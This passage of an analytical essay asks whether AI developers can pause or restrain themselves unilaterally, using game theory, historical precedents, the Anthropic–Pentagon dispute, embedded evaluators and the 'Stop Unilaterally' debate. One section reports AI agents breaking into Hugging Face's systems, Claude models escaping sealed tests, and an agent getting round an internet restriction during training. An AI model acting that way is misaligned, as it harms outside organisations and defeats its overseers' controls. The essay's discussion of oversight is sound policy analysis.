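It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI used the tactic that Anthropic refused. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic prohibited. If so, the department and Anthropic were fighting mainly over whether a supplier may set limits at all. They still disagree about what the limits were. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Anthropic says it objected only to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

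Here a customer penalised refusal, the reverse of the American campaign against foreign bribery, in which prosecutors fined firms that paid bribes. In the assurance version of the five-firm example, a firm whose four rivals all refuse gains 1 by refusing too. If a powerful customer fines every refuser 2, that gain becomes a loss of 1, and adopting the tactic is the better choice whatever the others do. All five would still be better off refusing together, with 3 each instead of 0, so a large enough customer can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

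The refusal also brought Anthropic some rewards. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. On 19 November, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. The sale shows that the company could survive the penalty, but not that the refusal made more money than it lost, because investors had many other reasons to buy. The department also found Claude hard to do without. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

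Anthropic sued twice because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate software, so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The majority decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of anything the company had said in public.

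That reasoning could affect others who refuse. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).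 On 20 November, nearly nine months after the ultimatum, Michael said the department was still not using Claude for anything that Anthropic refused to allow.

### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

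In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

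Neither company made these pauses conditional on what its rivals did, and the rivals did not pause. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

The pauses are easier to explain than a general slowdown would be. An AI system that hacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that bears so much of the risk has a selfish reason to stop and repair its controls, even if nobody follows. The August pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. They are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks on its own, but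 much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger that fell mostly on other people.

### A letter and an essay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement described the pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

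The signatories did not themselves promise to slow down, so they gave up little by signing. But if the companies are in an assurance game, an open letter can still help reassure them about one another's intentions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

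Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. It would give a team of evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes Amodei describing this as the key step for making any later promise about pace verifiable.

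Anthropic therefore acted alone on openness but left any slowdown to be agreed with other companies. This makes sense if the main obstacle to a joint slowdown is that companies can't see what their rivals are doing. It also puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, because a company that lets inspectors in can keep training at full speed, and a rival that doesn't follow gains far less than it would if the company paused.

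OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Supporting it did not always mean supporting a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied two weeks earlier that the industry did not need one, according to ETV Bharat.

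### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

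UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

These evaluators may not be fully independent. Gyges argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic, that some of its staff have close social ties to Anthropic employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

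OpenAI took longer and promised less access. In October, it dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors.

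| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models | Two assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks |
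| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, who report mainly to OpenAI's own staff |

The scale of the work comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

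Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the arrangement as honouring the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires much less, so a company that made both promises can keep the easier one and appear to have kept its word.

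Anthropic's example had an effect, since OpenAI announced its own programme about two months after Amodei's essay. But OpenAI's programme was a weaker version, and the Hugging Face attack, the accord and the threat of regulation also pushed OpenAI towards it.

### What it would cost to break these promises

| Restraint | Promise or act? | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Promise | Criticism, which Anthropic accepted in 2026 |
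| OpenAI's safeguards (2025) | Promise with an exception | Criticism, and possibly a fine in California |
| Anthropic's limits on military use (2026) | Act | Loss of reputation, set against the business it could win back |
| Pauses after incidents (2026) | Acts | Little, since each company set its own conditions for restarting |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Promises that the companies have begun to carry out | Public complaints by the evaluators |
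| White House accord (2026) | Promise | No legal penalty |

None of these promises carries a penalty large enough to hold a company to a costly pause. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, comes closest. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. A company with $40 billion a year in revenue takes in that much about every 13 minutes. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

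The evaluators' right to speak may matter more than the fine. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so outsiders would at least know where to be suspicious.

Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason for suspicion. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

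Those scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its models well and kept quiet about it would also have scored zero. A careful company has good reason to keep quiet about security. An evaluator with real access could tell such a company from one that had done nothing.

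## Do the models and precedents fit competing AI developers?

Circumstances helped a good deal in the cases where rivals followed a refusal. In 1974, only a few laboratories could join DNA from different organisms, so a short letter reached nearly all of them. American prosecutors could fine foreign companies for bribery because those companies needed American banks and investors. Competing AI developers share some of these circumstances but not others.

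### Can rivals see a pause?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a language model, the model learns basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company wanted to guard the model better and to improve its *alignment*, or how closely its behaviour matches what people want. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments.

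Rivals have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and nobody will see the new one. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But rivals can't count on this kind of evidence, because a company doesn't file a prospectus every time it slows down.

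Training a leading model takes a data centre too large to hide, but an outsider watching the building can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. AI training is therefore more like the Soviet Union's secret preparations for nuclear tests in 1961 than the explosions that followed. If two equally advanced developers agreed to stop and one secretly carried on for four months, it would gain about as much as a typical lead in this industry.

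Developers have begun to offer better evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the *perplexity* of its base models (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, and suggested using it to track progress. This shows rivals how fast OpenAI is moving without showing them how to build the models. But OpenAI takes the measurements itself, and a figure for base models misses any improvement from later training. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle check such figures.

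Checking another country is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND (2025), describes six largely independent ways for states to monitor one another's AI development, including security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. Baker's team thought these could eventually work with more research. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that today's technology could not confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

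In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way round this problem. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make only *inference* chips, which run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that nobody could train a leading model efficiently even with a large number of inference chips. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few chip factories, although they would also have to account for the training chips already in use.

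### What a lead of a few months can buy

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead", as opposed to "dropping out of the race". A six-month lead gives the developer six extra months for safety work, however it spreads them. It can stop completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve.

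Leads among American developers are short. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. By mid-November the leaders were almost level. OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one capabilities index and trailed it by three points on another, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

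How much seven months would help depends on how much work remains. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. If he is right, using up the lead to slow down would be useful only as part of an agreement with China.

A developer may also lose its lead while using it to delay a release. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The thief would have the model without having spent any time on safety. Christiano wants companies to pause before they build such a system, until both security and alignment have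 improved. Anthropic's six-week delay follows the same logic on a small scale.

People at Anthropic describe the value of being first in different ways. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, said in September that "You can't do safety from second place", a remark listed in the notes to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Amodei's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei admits that a company can also do this from second place. A company that slipped to second would still compete for customers and researchers, but it would have no lead to give up.

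### Can a developer start again?

A government that has kept its scientists and test sites can resume nuclear testing with one explosion, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. OpenAI also restarted easily after its two-week pause in August. Restarting after a pause of a year or more could be harder, because a developer has to keep paying for staff and data centres while it has less to sell.

Two writers disagree about how long a stop by the whole industry might last. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away for a long time. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger of an extremely long stop, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Both could be right,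 since investors might leave for ten years and then return. The inventors of the chip plan would consider a ten-year stop a success, even though an investor would consider it a failure.

For a single company, the main danger is that money moves to a rival. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. The rise suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a serious loss, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a year-long one.

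### How many developers would have to stop?

A handful of American companies lead AI, which gives it some resemblance to genetic engineering in 1974, but their followers are close behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Once people have copied such a model, nobody can withdraw it. The estimate is about a year old and the gap may have changed, but any pause longer than the gap has to include the followers too.

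As in the weak-link experiments, each additional developer makes joint restraint more fragile. If each independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. The effect of one breach depends on the danger. If only the most capable system could escape human control, a developer far behind could continue its work for some time without adding to the risk. If any system above a certain level could help terrorists make a biological weapon, every developer that reached that level would add to the risk.

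Britain faced this problem when slave ships changed their flags to avoid its patrols. AI is easier to control than the slave trade in one respect, because leading models need large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith sees as a significant source of leverage. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises estimates by the blogger Scott Alexander that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that chip export policy could shrink that ratio to 1.7 or raise it to 30. If these estimates are right, governments can partly choose how many rivals a pause would have to cover.

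A company avoids this question if it promises to pause only when everyone else does. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He replied "I think so", and added that coordination would be hard, according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. Such a promise may never take effect, like the nuclear test treaty that needs 44 ratifications.

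### Who would be hurt?

Unlike a company that pays bribes, a company that loses control of a dangerous AI can't escape most of the harm it does. Carlsmith therefore argues that the race may be a stag hunt (also called an assurance game) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, each of two countries puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it rushes to build superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%.

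To complete the example, suppose a country values a surviving world at 1 if it leads, 0.4 if its rival leads and 0.7 if they share the lead. If its rival holds back, the country gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 by holding back too and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by rushing. If its rival rushes, the country gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 by holding back and 0.33 by rushing, if each is equally likely to finish first. The country should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

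The result depends on what each country believes. A government that put the risk at 5% in every case would get more by rushing, whatever its rival did. It would also get 0.67 whether both countries rushed or both held back, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility and points out that such a contest is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

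Informed people disagree widely about the danger. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and thinks that AI systems could be taking over within 6 to 12 months. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. A developer that agrees with Decker has to be persuaded of the danger before it is reassured about its rivals.

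Other harms fall mostly on outsiders. If criminals use a model to rob a bank's customers, the developer may lose a lawsuit, but it doesn't lose everything. Bribery is a better precedent for these harms than germ weapons, which could infect the attacker's own troops.

### Rewards and penalties

Amodei says that thousands of candidates have interviewed at or joined Anthropic, and that many chose it because of a responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may cite the practice because they think it will help them fit in, but rivals could still adopt it in response.

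Customers are less likely to reward a pause. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that every week of restraint gives rivals time to release a better model and attract customers, investors and researchers. She also reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone who thinks so can still subscribe to the best chatbot. Governments could reward restraint when they buy AI, but the US Department of War did the opposite when it excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms.

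Penalties for developers that don't pause could work as they did for bribery. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. Exporters that could no longer pay bribes lobbied to have their rivals bound by the same rule, and a law on waiting would similarly turn Anthropic's small voluntary sacrifice into a rule for its American competitors.

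Foreign developers that need American chips or customers would also have something to lose. Those that need neither would be much harder to pressure. Britain used its navy against slave traders whose governments would not cooperate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks a country should be "willing to risk war" to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Using force against China, which has nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous than using it against Brazil was in 1850, when Brazil could do Britain little harm.

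### Would an agreement be legal?

The biologists who paused in 1974 had no products to sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to release new models more slowly, they would limit what their customers could buy. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement between AI developers to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies can still set technical standards together, so an agreement on how to test models would carry less legal risk than one on how fast to train them.

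Authorities have also punished rivals for agreeing to slow a technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement harmed the public, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect it. But company lawyers could not be sure a court would accept the distinction.

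Even a public offer to pause if others do carries some legal risk. In 2006, the American advertising firm Valassis settled charges that it had used a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, though the rival had not agreed to anything. A conditional promise about AI safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but it has a similar form.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) compared four ways to make developers stop when a model fails a safety test, ranging from public pressure to a legal requirement. They identified competition law as an obstacle to some of them, though a legal requirement removes that obstacle. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together, so the employees and executives who asked the government for help in *Pacing the Frontier* faced little antitrust risk. A company that stops without an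 agreement faces even less.

| Condition | AI developers in late 2026 | Precedent that fits | Precedent that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see restraint and its breach | Weak between companies, weaker between countries | Hidden Soviet test preparations, 1961 | Soviet test pause with American instruments on site, 1986 |
| The refuser has a lead or something else to fall back on | A few months at most | Test pause of 1958–61, when a breach gave the Soviet Union a head start | US biological weapons, with nuclear weapons in reserve |
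| The refuser can start again | Easy after weeks, disputed after a year or more | Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | Finland's landmines, which it had destroyed |
| Few actors matter | A handful lead, with others months behind | Slave trade, where ships changed flags | Biologists' pause, 1974 |
| Harm falls on adopters too | Yes for loss of control, much less for misuse | Germ weapons | Foreign bribery, except as a guide to misuse |
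| Others reward the refuser | Some recruits and customers do, but one government punished refusal | CVS, which had other income | Biologists, whose journals and funders could support a pause |
| Others can penalise adopters | Possible through chips and markets, but little law so far | American fines for foreign bribery | British naval action against weaker states |
| Competition law permits restraint | Yes for stopping alone or lobbying, doubtful for private agreements | Exporters' campaign for a bribery convention | Biologists' pause, agreed without products at stake |

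On these conditions, AI developers most resemble companies that stopped paying bribes before their rivals did. Refusing alone is likely to put a company at a disadvantage and be hard for others to observe, and a law that binds everyone may be the best way to spread the refusal. The main difference is that an AI developer may fear being destroyed by its own systems, while a company that pays bribes rarely fears that the bribes will destroy it.

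### "Stop unilaterally" and its critics

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against the idea that careful developers should stop. His essay *Against SURA* is named after "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a position he describes as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". As Mowshowitz quotes him, he says its supporters want companies that take the dangers seriously to stop, employees who do so to resign from AI companies, and countries that do so to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all whether or not their competitors carry on.

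Alexander still regards a global pause, his *Plan A*, as the best outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue from March 2026, the supporter of a pause repeatedly has to explain that both the United States and China would stop. That month, in *Open Thread 424* (2026), Alexander called it reasonable to ask companies to promise to stop if all the others did, but thought such a pause very unlikely. Under his *Plan C*, meant for a world where the global pause never comes, careful companies would stay ahead, use their lead to make AI safe and release it "at the last possible moment before the racing non-alignment-pilled AI ..." (quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026).

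His case is strongest when one compares the outcomes without a global pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would give humanity a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. Without a pause, that chance is 80% if a careful company leads and 50% if a careless one does. If the careful companies carry on, the overall chance is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.5%. If they stop for good, they would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 70% to do as well.

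The result in that example depends on how much safer the careful company is. If alignment is so difficult that a careful leader has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster and a careless one 15%, stopping does as well as continuing if it raises the chance of a global pause to 16%. Alexander is far more hopeful. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a more than 90% chance of working. Habryka answered that it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

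Decker supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the followers would catch up, and tighter competition would push everyone towards riskier choices. This argument fits the models in which having more close rivals increases the danger. But it also implies that a leader has to use its advantage for safety at some point, and Decker doesn't show that the leader will.

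### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) accused Alexander of attacking the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller research on capabilities too. It moves the staff to alignment work and products, so it doesn't need to lay anyone off. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes the training.

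The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and could adjust the definition as others joined. Like Osgood's scheme for reducing tension, the pause limits the loss if nobody responds. In the invented example, suppose a failed pause reduces the careful companies' lead and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 78%. To break even, the pause would then have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 21%, whereas a permanent stop would have to raise it to 70%.

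Irving also disputes the belief that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause unconditionally. A company that makes the conditional promise must later use ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and how they would react, to judge whether the condition has been met. Companies don't usually act on evidence like that. A board can understand an instruction to stop a training run, but its members could argue for months about whether a Chinese competitor has slowed enough.

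The same difficulty arises in deciding when to end Irving's own pause. If a rival postpones one training run and continues another, the paused company has to decide whether that counts as following. If it decides that it does, it stays paused and keeps losing money. It could reduce this problem by setting a date and naming the evidence in advance. For example, it might resume in four months unless evaluators inside two named rivals confirm that those companies have stopped their largest runs.

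Rivals might still wait for the date to pass, as the last firm does in the bribery example when four others set a deadline. This is largely an empirical question, and the pauses of summer 2026 provide little evidence, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped in order to invite others to follow. Anthropic's delay from November to January comes closer to Irving's plan, since the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, but it has not made the restart depend on what its rivals do.

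Lifland proposes a similar sequence for the United States. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, in the essay Lifland was answering, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

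Harris thinks a formal treaty with China is out of reach because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Bush and Gorbachev cut their tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without a treaty, so mutual restraint does not always require one. But each side could see the other bring weapons home from foreign bases, and a halt in AI research would be much harder to observe.

### Is it wrong to build it even if others will?

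Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that, with so much uncertainty, the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. He thinks the practical differences between them are smaller than they seem, and that resignations and public warnings clearly work. He also thinks extreme versions of stopping could damage Plan C, but moderate ones would probably help it. These are claims about consequences, so evidence could change his mind or Alexander's.

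His main objection is moral. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and needs an extremely good reason not to. Alexander pointed out that people who use leading AI models also support their development. Mowshowitz replied that using a product is nothing like working to create the danger, and that it is no excuse to say somebody else would do it anyway. Glover's principle of divisibility partly supports both of them, since a customer who pays $20 a month bears some responsibility, but far less than the engineer who designs the next model.

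The objection holds only if building a dangerous AI is an act of harm, like the hired killer's, and doesn't prevent a larger risk than it creates. Alexander would answer that a safety researcher who resigns may make the outcome worse, as George's refusal did at the weapons laboratory. Mowshowitz doesn't treat the prohibition as absolute. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules regardless of their results), and he accepts that people must at some point weigh harms and benefits. But he wants those who decide to go ahead to admit that they are doing something evil.

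Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. Alexander's *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons* distinguished weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence, from those that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate. Buterin argues that racing ahead belongs in the first group, because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and must therefore win. He finds little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist demand that the United States dominate AI. He argues that a good rule is one that would make the world better if everybody followed it.

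Carlsmith illustrates his worry with two countries that each believe their own AI would be safer than the other's. At least one of them must be wrong. If both follow the rule "race if you are the careful one", both race, and neither has the lead that was supposed to justify racing.

Alexander can reply, as Glover did about disarmament, that a rule has to take account of what others will actually do. If only conscientious companies obey the rule "stop", companies without a conscience will do the work instead. He could also say that a company should race only if it really is more careful, whatever it believes about itself. This second reply would be more convincing if outsiders could compare how careful the companies are, which embedded evaluators may eventually make possible.

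Better evidence would narrow the dispute without ending it. Suppose everyone agreed that a careful company ran a 10% risk of killing everybody, and that if it stopped, its rivals would carry on and run a 20% risk. Alexander's reasoning would favour carrying on. But someone who thinks no company may impose a 10% risk of death on people who never agreed to it would still tell the company to stop.
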